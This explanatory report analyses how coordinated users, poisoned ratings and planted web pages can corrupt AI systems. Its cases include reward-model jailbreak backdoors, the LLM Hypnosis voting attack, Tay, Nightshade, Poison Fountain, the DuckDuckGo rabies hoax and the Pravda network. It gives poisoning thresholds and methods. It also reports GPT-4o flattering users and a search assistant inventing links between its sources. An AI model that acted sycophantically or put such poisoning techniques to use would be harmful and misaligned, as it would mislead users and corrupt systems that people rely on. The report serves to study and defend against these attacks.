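Assistants also learn from ratings, usually through a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attack in which a dishonest rater adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. The rater hopes that the finished assistant will obey any harmful request containing that word.

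The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 of them, cut the smaller model's accuracy at preferring safe answers from 73% to about 43% when the trigger word was present, with no drop when it was absent. The assistant itself was much harder to corrupt. Creating the backdoor took about 5% bad ratings, or roughly 2,100, in models with either 7 billion or 13 billion weights, though 3% was enough for a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr called the method "surprisingly robust" and thought that 5% might be impractical for an attacker. They assumed that the developer did not check the ratings and used the same prompts in both steps, so a different process could give a different figure.

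*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with the powers of an ordinary user, who can choose what to ask and vote on the answer but cannot write it. The attacker words the question so that the model sometimes makes a false statement, then votes for the false version. The researchers simulated this with a 7-billion-weight model and 2,000 items of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. They trained the model mainly with KTO, a method that learns directly from upvotes and downvotes without a separate reward model.

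One false claim was that an invented animal called the "wag" exists. On two-option questions about fictional things, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. With only 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the financial news figure still reached 73%. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, probably because the ordinary votes were about other things and did not contradict them. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

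The false facts mostly disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 2,000 poisoned votes out of 5,000, it went back to what it had learned in pretraining. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. By contrast, with the original 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the model's solutions to coding tasks left out a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows with a new claim.

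The training method may also matter more than they acknowledge. When they switched to direct preference optimisation, they reported only 11% on the two-option questions and 5% in free answers. They describe the effects as comparable to the earlier ones, but 11% is far below 51%. Commercial developers may also have safeguards that the simulation lacked.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, uncoordinated feedback from ordinary users helped make ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

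OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' votes also sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account says how much of the shift came from the votes alone.

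OpenAI released the update because automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It later called the decision to release the model "the wrong call".

### Do large numbers protect the developer?

A developer might object that a few hundred people can't matter among millions, and there are good reasons to think so. Jackson and colleagues say Composer's reward is so noisy that training progresses only with large batches of data. A small group adds little to such a batch. If 1,000 programmers each sent Tab 500 requests a day, they would account for only 0.125% of its traffic.

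Whether that is enough depends on how strongly everyone else feels. Suppose that a model can answer a question in two ways, and that honest users approve of the first answer more often than the second, by a difference d. A group casts a share s of the votes on each answer, always against the first and for the second. The second answer then comes out ahead if

s > d/(1 + d).

If honest users approve of one answer 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, the group needs about 17% of the votes to make the second answer win. If they approve of the second answer 79% of the time, the group needs only 1%. A small group is therefore unlikely to make an assistant give answers that most people dislike, but it could decide between two answers that people like about equally, such as recommendations for similar brands or software libraries.

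A model's behaviour on a subject also depends mainly on votes on that subject. The 1,000 programmers would have little influence on ordinary Python, which far more people write, but they could easily outnumber the users of an obscure library. Votes on other subjects can matter too, because a model generalises between subjects, but in Hillel and colleagues' experiment 10,000 of them did little to dilute 100 coordinated votes.

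Noise in user votes protects a model less than it seems to, because random disagreements cancel out as the number of votes grows, leaving any tendency that users share. The many votes on GPT-4o came from people with no common plan, but their shared liking for agreeable answers may still have made the model more agreeable.

Release tests are better at catching general damage than narrow changes. One of Cursor's tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' work, so outsiders cannot influence it through their feedback. But it measures coding ability, so a model that had learned to favour one library could still score well. GitHub tests its candidate suggestion models on prepared cases, then has engineers use them in their daily work, and finally runs A/B tests that track how often users accept or hide suggestions. The engineers may be the most useful of these checks against a subtle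 shift, since at OpenAI it was people who sensed that something was wrong.

Honest users can also undo a shift after release by rejecting the model's new behaviour, and in a five-hour cycle their reactions reach the next version the same day. This works only if they notice the problem. A programmer will quickly reject code that crashes, but may well accept code that runs correctly with a security check missing. The system will then record the acceptance as a success.

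## What have coordinated users done to learning systems so far?

Groups of users have got AI systems to publish false and offensive statements, but nobody has publicly shown that such a group changed the weights of a large commercial language model. In the clearest recent success, a search engine falsely reported Donald Trump's death in June 2026 because of text it retrieved. In most other cases, the evidence shows what people tried to do but little about what the system learned.

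A campaign can change a system's weights, the index it searches, or only its output, as when a chatbot repeats a sentence on request. The user sees the same false sentence in each case, but the developer has to fix each one differently. The table lists the main public cases and what changed in each, as far as anyone has shown.

| Date | System | Who coordinated | What the system took in | Demonstrated change |
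|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | reCAPTCHA | 4chan users | Wrong answers to a word test | None |
| 2016 | Microsoft's Tay | Twitter users | Tweets sent to the chatbot | Output |
| 2017–18 | Gmail's spam filter | Spammer groups | False "not spam" reports | None made public |
| 2020 | VirusTotal | Unknown | Altered copies of ransomware | Contents of a shared malware collection |
| From 2024 | Image generators | Artists using Nightshade | Altered pictures | Weights, but only of researchers' own models |
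| 2024 | Google Search | Reddit users in London | Insincere restaurant tips | Search results |
| 2026 | Web crawlers | Poison Fountain | Faulty code and text | A few pages in a public crawl |
| 2026 | DuckDuckGo's Search Assist | Reddit's r/poisonai | A news story based on a joke | Index and output |

### Wrong answers to reCAPTCHA

Websites used reCAPTCHA to keep out automated programs. It showed each visitor two distorted words. One had a known answer, which reCAPTCHA used to check that the visitor was human. The other came from a scanned book or newspaper, and text-recognition software had failed to read it. When enough visitors typed the same answer for the second word, reCAPTCHA accepted it and could use that word to test other people.

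In April 2009, *Time* magazine held an online poll for its list of the world's most influential people. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, ran programs that voted for the board's founder, Christopher Poole, and *Time* added reCAPTCHA to stop them. Some of the voters then agreed to type the same obscene word in place of every word that reCAPTCHA had not yet identified. If reCAPTCHA accepted the obscene word often enough, their programs could pass the test by typing it too.

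Paul Lamere, a software researcher who wrote about the campaign at the time, reported that this part of it failed. The group could not supply enough wrong answers to outweigh the answers from other reCAPTCHA users, so its members solved the tests by hand, and Poole still won the poll.

The attempt failed largely because of reCAPTCHA's design. Its developers wrote in 2008 that the system required three matching human answers before it accepted a reading that no recognition program had suggested. If a group supplies a share s of all answers and the system hands out words at random, the chance that the first three answers to a word all come from the group is s³. For a group with 1% of the answers, that is one in a million. Unlike people who rate an assistant's answers, the 4chan users could not concentrate their effort on a few items, because they could not choose which words they saw.

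### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later. Tay imitated the speech of a young American woman, and Microsoft advertised that it would learn from the public. Tay's website said "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went*.

Some users sent racist and sexist messages to Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, and it began to post similar ones. Tay tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account, or about 100 times a minute, far too often for staff to read each tweet before it appeared. People noticed the problem at once because the tweets were public. Microsoft deleted many of the tweets before it took Tay offline.

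A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and attributed the tweets to a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, without explaining what the vulnerability was.

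Users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post many of its worst tweets by telling it to "repeat after me", which required no learning. However, Microsoft never made clear whether it had built in this behavior or Tay had learned it. Other tweets went beyond repetition. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up." eWeek described Tay as parroting users at first and later generating offensive posts of its own.

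The Holocaust answer still doesn't prove that users had changed Tay's weights. Tay could have learned the phrase from the text Microsoft trained it on before release. It could have stored users' tweets and reused them as replies, which would be closer to retrieval than to training. Or Microsoft could have been updating the weights during the day, as the website's promise suggests. "It was made up" is also a grammatical reply to almost any question about whether something happened, so Tay may have produced it without any specific link to the Holocaust. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to ask the pre-launch version the same questions, and Microsoft has not published such a comparison.

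Tay's benign tweets, taken alone, could mislead observers too. Later that day, it posted several nearly identical messages in favour of gender equality. Abby Ohlheiser of *The Washington Post* suspected that Microsoft's staff had started to edit its replies.

On 30 March, Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during testing. It posted about drugs, got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second, and went offline again. Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo, that December. Tay shows that a crowd can take over a chatbot's output within hours, but it is much weaker evidence about poisoned training data than its reputation suggests.

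### False reports to Gmail

Gmail users can report that a message was wrongly marked as spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's research on abuse, described how some of the most advanced spammer groups used this feature to report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They aimed to shift the boundary the filter had learned between good mail and bad, so that later spam would get through. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

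Google evidently noticed the attempts, since Bursztein could date them, but he does not say whether any of them worked. Google would have had good reason not to disclose a success, since doing so would encourage other spammers to copy it. Bursztein advises developers to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and to delay what they do give. A company that follows this advice would probably keep quiet about the outcome whether or not the filter held.

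Laboratory evidence shows that the danger was real. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. They also designed narrower attacks that stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. But their main attack aimed to ruin the filter, whereas Gmail's spammers wanted its filter to work normally on everything except their own messages. SpamBayes was also far simpler than Gmail's filter, which, according to Bursztein, combines several classifiers with senders' reputations and other signals.

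Bursztein does not list Google's response to each attempt. The general advice is to limit how much of the training data any small group of accounts can supply, and to compare each new version of a filter with the previous one on the same traffic before releasing it.

Users can also coordinate feedback to harm someone else. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Apple's and Google's app stores. Bursztein calls this one of the most egregious attempts of the year, but again does not report the result. Such a campaign can affect a store that averages ratings without training a model, so it is a poor guide to what the same people could do to a model's weights.

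### Altered malware on VirusTotal

Anyone can upload a suspicious file to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans it with dozens of antivirus programs. Security companies use the resulting collection to study malware and train their own detectors. The US non-profit MITRE includes a 2020 incident in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, based on an investigation by the security company McAfee.

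McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples' code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same creation time. The researchers concluded that somebody had used a program to produce variants of a single original file. Some variants could not run, but antivirus programs still assigned them to the ransomware family.

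This is good evidence that the data was contaminated, because the collection contained mislabeled files. A detector trained on them could learn to treat harmless features of broken files as signs of ransomware, or overestimate how common the family was. The ATLAS entry does not show that this happened to any company's detector, or who uploaded the files and why. One person with a script could have uploaded them all, so the case may not involve coordinated users.

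### Nightshade

Image generators learn from captioned pictures, many of which developers collected from the web without asking the artists. In January 2024, a team at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. The alterations are hard for people to see, but they make a picture of one thing, such as a dog, resemble something else to a model in training. If the caption still reads "dog", the model learns the wrong association. Artists don't need to plan together, because the program makes their separate alterations reinforce each other.

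Nightshade's inventors tested it on models they trained themselves. Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open image generator, produced for a particular prompt, and the damage spread to related prompts. The inventors reported 250,000 downloads in the first five days, but downloads don't measure how many altered pictures ended up in any developer's dataset. No commercial image generator is known to have been damaged by them.

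The inventors say that the protective alterations to the pictures survive ordinary handling, such as cropping, compression and screenshots. But a developer can use a tool built to remove them. In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented one such tool, LightShed, which recognised pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time and could then remove most of the effect.

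Nightshade's inventors warned from the start that it would probably not stay effective indefinitely. They can release a new version, but artists cannot update pictures that a crawler has already copied. A developer who keeps those copies can wait for a removal tool and then clean them all. Nightshade is therefore most likely to work against developers who train soon after collecting pictures and do not check for it.

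### A steakhouse in London

In October 2024, members of Reddit's London forum began praising Angus Steakhouse, a chain that many Londoners regard as a tourist trap. They were tired of their favourite restaurants filling up with visitors who had found them through Reddit and social media. They hoped to mislead tourists, search engines and the AI systems that learn from Reddit by recommending the chain instead. Google had agreed a deal with Reddit that February for direct access to new posts.

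The plan changed Google's search results within days. When a reporter for the technology site Ars Technica searched for the best steak sandwich in London, Reddit came first, and the result included new threads praising Angus Steakhouse. The reporter's searches produced no AI-written summary. The campaign had therefore reached the index that such summaries draw on, but the test did not show that it had reached an AI answer, let alone that any model had trained on the posts.

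The campaign's members discussed it openly on the forum, which also limited its effect. Anyone who opened one of the threads could see that the users were joking, and a language model given enough of the discussion could detect this too. Google announced no response, but with ordinary use the threads would sink down the results anyway as newer posts replaced them.

### Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain want to damage AI models in general. The project asks website owners to place hidden links on their pages that lead AI crawlers to faulty training data (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The technology news site *The Register* reported on it on 11 January 2026, within days of its launch. In their statement, the organisers cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings that machine intelligence threatens humanity,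 and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

An anonymous source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, the members might know which sites developers collect data from and what the developers' filters miss. But nobody has confirmed the claim, and the source is part of the project, which gains credibility and publicity from it.

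The project also promises a "practically endless stream" of poisoned data, but the supply matters less than how much of it crawlers collect. Zhang and colleagues traced 14 of the project's documents in Common Crawl, which suggests that its reach over its first six months was tiny, though other copies may have gone unnoticed. There is no public evidence of damage to any model. Landymore wrote at the launch that it was unclear how many sites would join and whether companies could easily filter out the poisoned data.

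### The president's death from rabies

The Reddit group r/poisonai, which AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) calls r/poison, also began in January 2026. By late June it had about 45,000 subscribers. Its members post absurd claims in the style of real news and describe the group as a source of accurate and verified information. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* cites a claim that a US regulator had ruled that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. The members' favourite invention was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In one version, Vance had first bitten and infected President Trump, who supposedly died on 7 June.

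DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature writes short answers above the search engine's results. In June, users who asked it about Trump were shown an answer saying that the president had reportedly died of rabies on 7 June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited two sources. One was an article on a site called WKNA49 that presented the invented story as news. The other was a real ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, and it did not mention Trump.

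So the joke reached the AI's answer through another website. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes it as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI. If that is right, one automated system published the joke as news and another repeated it as fact.

The rewriting made the story much more convincing. The Reddit post that AdNews quotes gave Vance's age as 205. It also said that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had called the bite safe based on an article he had written in red crayon on a restaurant's colouring sheet. In the WKNA49 version, the crayon article became "literature Kennedy produced during his youth", and the source of the story became "sources familiar with the situation". Hardly anyone would believe the first version, but the second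 had lost most of the signs that it was a joke, and a filter that judged text by its style would probably have scored it higher.

Retrieval explains DuckDuckGo's answer far better than training does, although AdNews wrote that the company's language model had "absorbed" the claim. DuckDuckGo describes Search Assist as scanning the web for relevant content and generating an answer from what it finds, with links to one or two sources. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among the outside models that the company's AI tools rely on. OpenAI released that model ten months before the supposed death, which also makes retrieval the more likely explanation. The campaign changed what the search index contained and what the model wrote from it, but probably didn't change any model's weights.

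Dellinger also blames the model for inventing connections between its sources, and the ABC citation supports this. The planted story supplied the false claim, but the system itself presented an unrelated death as a second confirmation.

The news site Futurism noticed and reported the false answer, and other outlets followed on 25 June. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the result and promised further updates. The answer could have been online for up to 18 days, but nobody has published how long it stayed up or how many people saw it.

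Reddit took no action against the group. A spokesperson told AdNews that r/poisonai was "clearly satire" and so did not generally count as misleading under the site's rules. That rule is reasonable for people who read the posts on Reddit, where the group's name shows that they are satire, but it does not protect a system that takes in the same claim from another site. The spokesperson also said that Reddit had improved its detection of fake behaviour and was blocking 23 million views of spam a day, but that figure is for spam in general.

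### Why is there no confirmed change to a large model's weights?

To confirm such a change, someone would have to show that a model was trained on the planted material and that it behaves differently from a version trained without it. Outsiders can't do either with a commercial model, because its training data is secret and retraining it would cost too much. The developer could at least search the data, but has little reason to publish an embarrassing result.

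The closest confirmed case is the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, though the users whose votes contributed to it had not coordinated. The effect was so broad that the public noticed it within days. A model that only favored one brand of software would not have attracted that attention.

Retrieval failures are much easier to prove than training failures. Search Assist linked to its sources, so a reporter could trace a false answer to the false article the same day. A model that learned a falsehood in training provides no such links, and months may pass between the campaign and the release of the first model that could have learned from it. By then the false answer looks like any other mistake. The public record would therefore contain more retrieval cases than training cases even if both kinds of attack succeeded equally often.

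A simple calculation shows how little the absence of confirmed cases can mean. Suppose that there have been N independent campaigns, that each changes a model's weights with probability p, and that outsiders can confirm a successful one with probability v. The chance of seeing no confirmed case is

(1 − pv)ᴺ.

If 20 campaigns all succeeded and each had a 5% chance of being confirmed, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no confirmed cases. If each had a 50% chance of being confirmed, that would fall to about one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, but the chance of confirmation is surely low for commercial language models, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that campaigns fail.

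There are better reasons to think that most of the campaigns described here failed to change weights. r/poisonai spreads its effort over hundreds of unrelated jokes. Even the most popular one produced only dozens of posts about Vance's death, against an enormous amount of genuine news that shows he is alive. The 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments all trained the model to give the same response to a trigger that almost never appeared in clean text. A group that wrote 250 consistent pages about the tap water in Aldmere would have a much better chance of changing weights than one that contradicts the daily news.

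Filtering is a less convincing reason. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial models are hard to poison because AI companies clean their data, and that the danger is greater for specialised systems in hospitals and banks, which often have narrower datasets and fewer checks. The point about narrow datasets is plausible, since fewer genuine documents compete with the planted ones. But the article gives no measurements of commercial filters, and the public filters that researchers have tested barely distinguish true text from false. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews the opposite, that poisoning attacks are "pretty effective", also without measurements. The only success in the AdNews article is the Search Assist answer, which did not require poisoning a model.

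So few Poison Fountain pages have been captured that the campaign has more likely failed so far than succeeded unnoticed. Hidden campaigns are harder to judge. Nearly all the groups that targeted generative AI in these cases announced what they were doing, because they wanted to protest or to amuse each other. A company that wants a model to recommend its products has good reason to keep quiet, and the public record would probably look the same whether or not it had succeeded.

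Outsiders can partly test whether a known campaign affected a model's training by switching off web search and putting the same questions to two versions of the model, one with a training cutoff before the campaign and one with a cutoff after it. If only the later version gives the campaign's false answer, and gives it repeatedly, training is the likely cause. The test works best for an invented claim that nobody would make by accident, such as that Vance died at the age of 205. It is much less useful for a restaurant recommendation, which some people may make sincerely.

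## Can propaganda and marketing steer AI answers through newly published pages?

Newly published pages can change a chatbot's answers within days if the chatbot searches the web and few other pages cover the subject. A BBC reporter did this with one invented article, and a Chinese television investigation did it with about ten. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, has also got its pages into chatbots' answers. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and nobody has shown that the network changed a model's weights.

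The usual method is to publish a claim many times, in slightly different forms, so that crawlers and search tools find it. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of entering an index, 100 copies have a 63% chance of getting at least one in. A model that retrieves several copies may also treat them as if they were independent confirmation. In Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Li Chaozhuo argues that a model cannot reliably determine whether agreement between sites reflects a real consensus.

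The effect depends on how much else there is to find. If F planted pages and G genuine pages match a question equally well, and the system picks among them at random, the expected planted share of what it reads is

F/(F + G).

If only five genuine pages covered Aldmere's water, twenty copies of the false story would make up 80% of the results. If 2,000 genuine pages covered a national election, twenty false ones would make up about 1%. Real search engines also rank pages by reputation, which usually helps the genuine ones.

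Deduplication removes most near-copies, so they are less useful for influencing training. Translations avoid this removal because an article in Finnish shares almost no word sequences with the same article in French.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network copies articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translates them automatically and republishes them on dozens of sites. The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

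A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, warned that the network's real audience might be AI. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), its researchers counted 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains. Ten randomly chosen sites published an average of 213 articles each in 48 hours, from which the researchers estimated that the whole network publishes more than 3.6 million a year. The estimate is rough because one site, for Serbian speakers, published over half of the articles in the sample. The true total is probably higher, since the US site, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten together.

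Few people read these sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. The sites have no search function and contain obvious translation errors. The researchers concluded that the operators were probably writing for crawlers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. They also suggested that the operators might want to saturate the internet, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in several places. The low readership could also mean that this is a low-budget operation that fails to attract people. The American Sunlight Project did not test any chatbots, and acknowledged that outsiders do not know whether developers remove the duplicates.

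### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots for *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Analysts asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three types of prompt for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" one assumed it was true, and a "malign" one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Axios reported the results on 6 March 2025 in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*.

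At least some of these false claims reached the answers through retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 as its source for a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. A developer could hardly have trained a new model on that article and released it in two weeks. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims. For answers without such a link, the audit cannot show where the claim came from.

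Researchers at European universities soon got a much lower figure. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, and only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

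| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers scored as false | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda pages | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The audits' rates of false answers differ by a factor of nearly seven, but their rates of answers containing links differ by a factor of only about 1.5. Links can be counted objectively, while the rate of false answers depends heavily on how researchers ask questions and score answers.

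The choice of prompts probably explains most of the difference. NewsGuard gave the German broadcaster DW unpublished figures, apparently from this audit, in which about 16% of neutral and leading prompts produced a wrong answer. If the figures are from this audit, about 48 of the 300 answers to those prompts were wrong, as were about 103 of the 150 answers to malign prompts, or almost 70%. Malign prompts test whether a propagandist can use a chatbot to write propaganda, so they reveal little about what an ordinary user would see.

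Alyukov and colleagues took five of their prompts from NewsGuard and based five more on very specific claims from Pravda sites. The other three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, which made the set easier for the chatbots. The set had only 13 prompts, each asked 32 times, so replacing one that fooled no chatbot with one that always fooled every chatbot would have raised the overall rate by 7.7 percentage points.

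Differences in scoring explain less of the gap between the two 2025 audits. NewsGuard counted a false claim as misinformation even if the chatbot added a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. An earlier NewsGuard audit, from June 2024, gives a rough measure of the effect. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, 152 of its 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and another 29 did so with a disclaimer. Counting the disclaimers as failures raises the rate from 26.7% to 31.8%, a noticeable increase but far too small to explain the gap. The remaining difference may come from the choice of chatbots, or from changes that developers made in the seven weeks after NewsGuard's results appeared.

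The lower figure does not show whether retrieval or training caused the false answers either. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other 17 could have come from training, from other websites, or from a model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. Alyukov and colleagues' *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025) explains that each chatbot determined whether to search, so the researchers did not compare answers with and without search.

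### Manipulation or missing coverage?

Alyukov and colleagues attributed the links to data voids, subjects on which searches find little reliable material. Of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the very specific prompts. None of the 96 answers to the three broad prompts did. The researchers argued that if grooming worked, Pravda links should have appeared across all kinds of questions. They recommended more reporting on neglected subjects and warned against exaggerating Russia's influence, partly because propagandists exaggerate it themselves to justify their budgets.

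Their results are good evidence that Pravda has not changed chatbots' answers about the war in general. They are weaker evidence against manipulation, because a campaign that works through retrieval should succeed mainly on subjects that few other sources cover. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how propagandists can exploit such a void by spreading a story across fringe sites until AI systems pick it up. Inventing an event creates a void automatically, because no honest reporter has covered it. Ridl, a site of analysis about Russia, also argues that the two audits are compatible.

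Alyukov and colleagues thought it unlikely that Pravda targets voids deliberately, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles indiscriminately will fill some voids even if its operators don't intend it to, and the user gets the same false answer either way.

Voids can also close. In an informal test in November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried two of NewsGuard's prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. This is encouraging, but NewsGuard's audit had made those claims well known. Retesting old claims can show that corrections reach chatbots, but not how chatbots would handle a false story published the same day.

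### Has Pravda reached the training data?

Pages from the Pravda network are now in Common Crawl, a web archive used as raw material for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site provides a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy for a crawler to collect.

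Even if a single snapshot contained all 40,000 pages, they would make up only about one in 50,000 of its pages. If they survived curation at the 8.7% rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for unfiltered pages in FineWeb's pipeline, about 3,500 would remain, or fewer if many were near-copies. That is still far more than 250, the number of planted documents that both DFRLab and Caixin Global cite as enough to compromise a model. But that figure comes from Souly and colleagues' test of a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, which no clean text contradicted. Pravda's articles make many different claims, and those about the war compete with an enormous amount of genuine reporting. DFRLab predicts that the pages will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers, but it has not tested a model trained on them.

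The researchers did test an older model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, for other propaganda. They gave this Meta model, which has no chat training, the first sentence of an article and let it continue. The Russian state outlet RT had published the article in January 2023, repeating a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl captured the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.

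The model was continuing the text from its weights, so this result comes from training. It does not show that a chatbot built on the model would endorse the story, since a model can reproduce a false article and still call it false when a user asks. It also does not show how the article got into Meta's data, which could have included copies from other sites.

Inclusion in Common Crawl was not enough for the model to reproduce a page. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's articles. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, entered the archive without their text because the sites load it with scripts that Common Crawl does not run. The archive did capture the text of press releases on Glassbridge sites, and the model reproduced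 one about a Chinese television documentary almost exactly. Pravda remains untested because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

Blocking Pravda's domains would not remove every route its claims can take into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network's pages. If a Wikipedia editor repeats a false claim from one of those pages, the claim can enter training data as Wikipedia text.

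### One page about hot dogs

Companies also try to influence chatbots for marketing, through generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI systems will quote it. GEO can be harmless, such as when a company states a product's specifications clearly, but some companies invent reviews or publish rankings that put themselves first.

In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little effort it takes to steer AI answers with a new page. He published an article on his personal website about the technology journalists who were best at eating hot dogs, ranked himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours. That is too fast for the claim to have come from training,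 so the systems must have retrieved it from the web.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed practically no searches for the subject. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, the AI continued to name Germain. He suspects that his BBC report and several blog posts had strengthened his claim to the title, even though the BBC report said the claim was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can make it easier to find without making a model less likely to repeat it. But this was only one attempt, and it may have failed for another reason.

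Germain also found AI answers about health products and retirement savings that relied on companies' promotional material. These cases matter more than the hot dog example, but they show the material's effect less clearly because nobody recorded the systems' answers before it appeared.

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam rules also apply to AI answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

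### The wristband that did not exist

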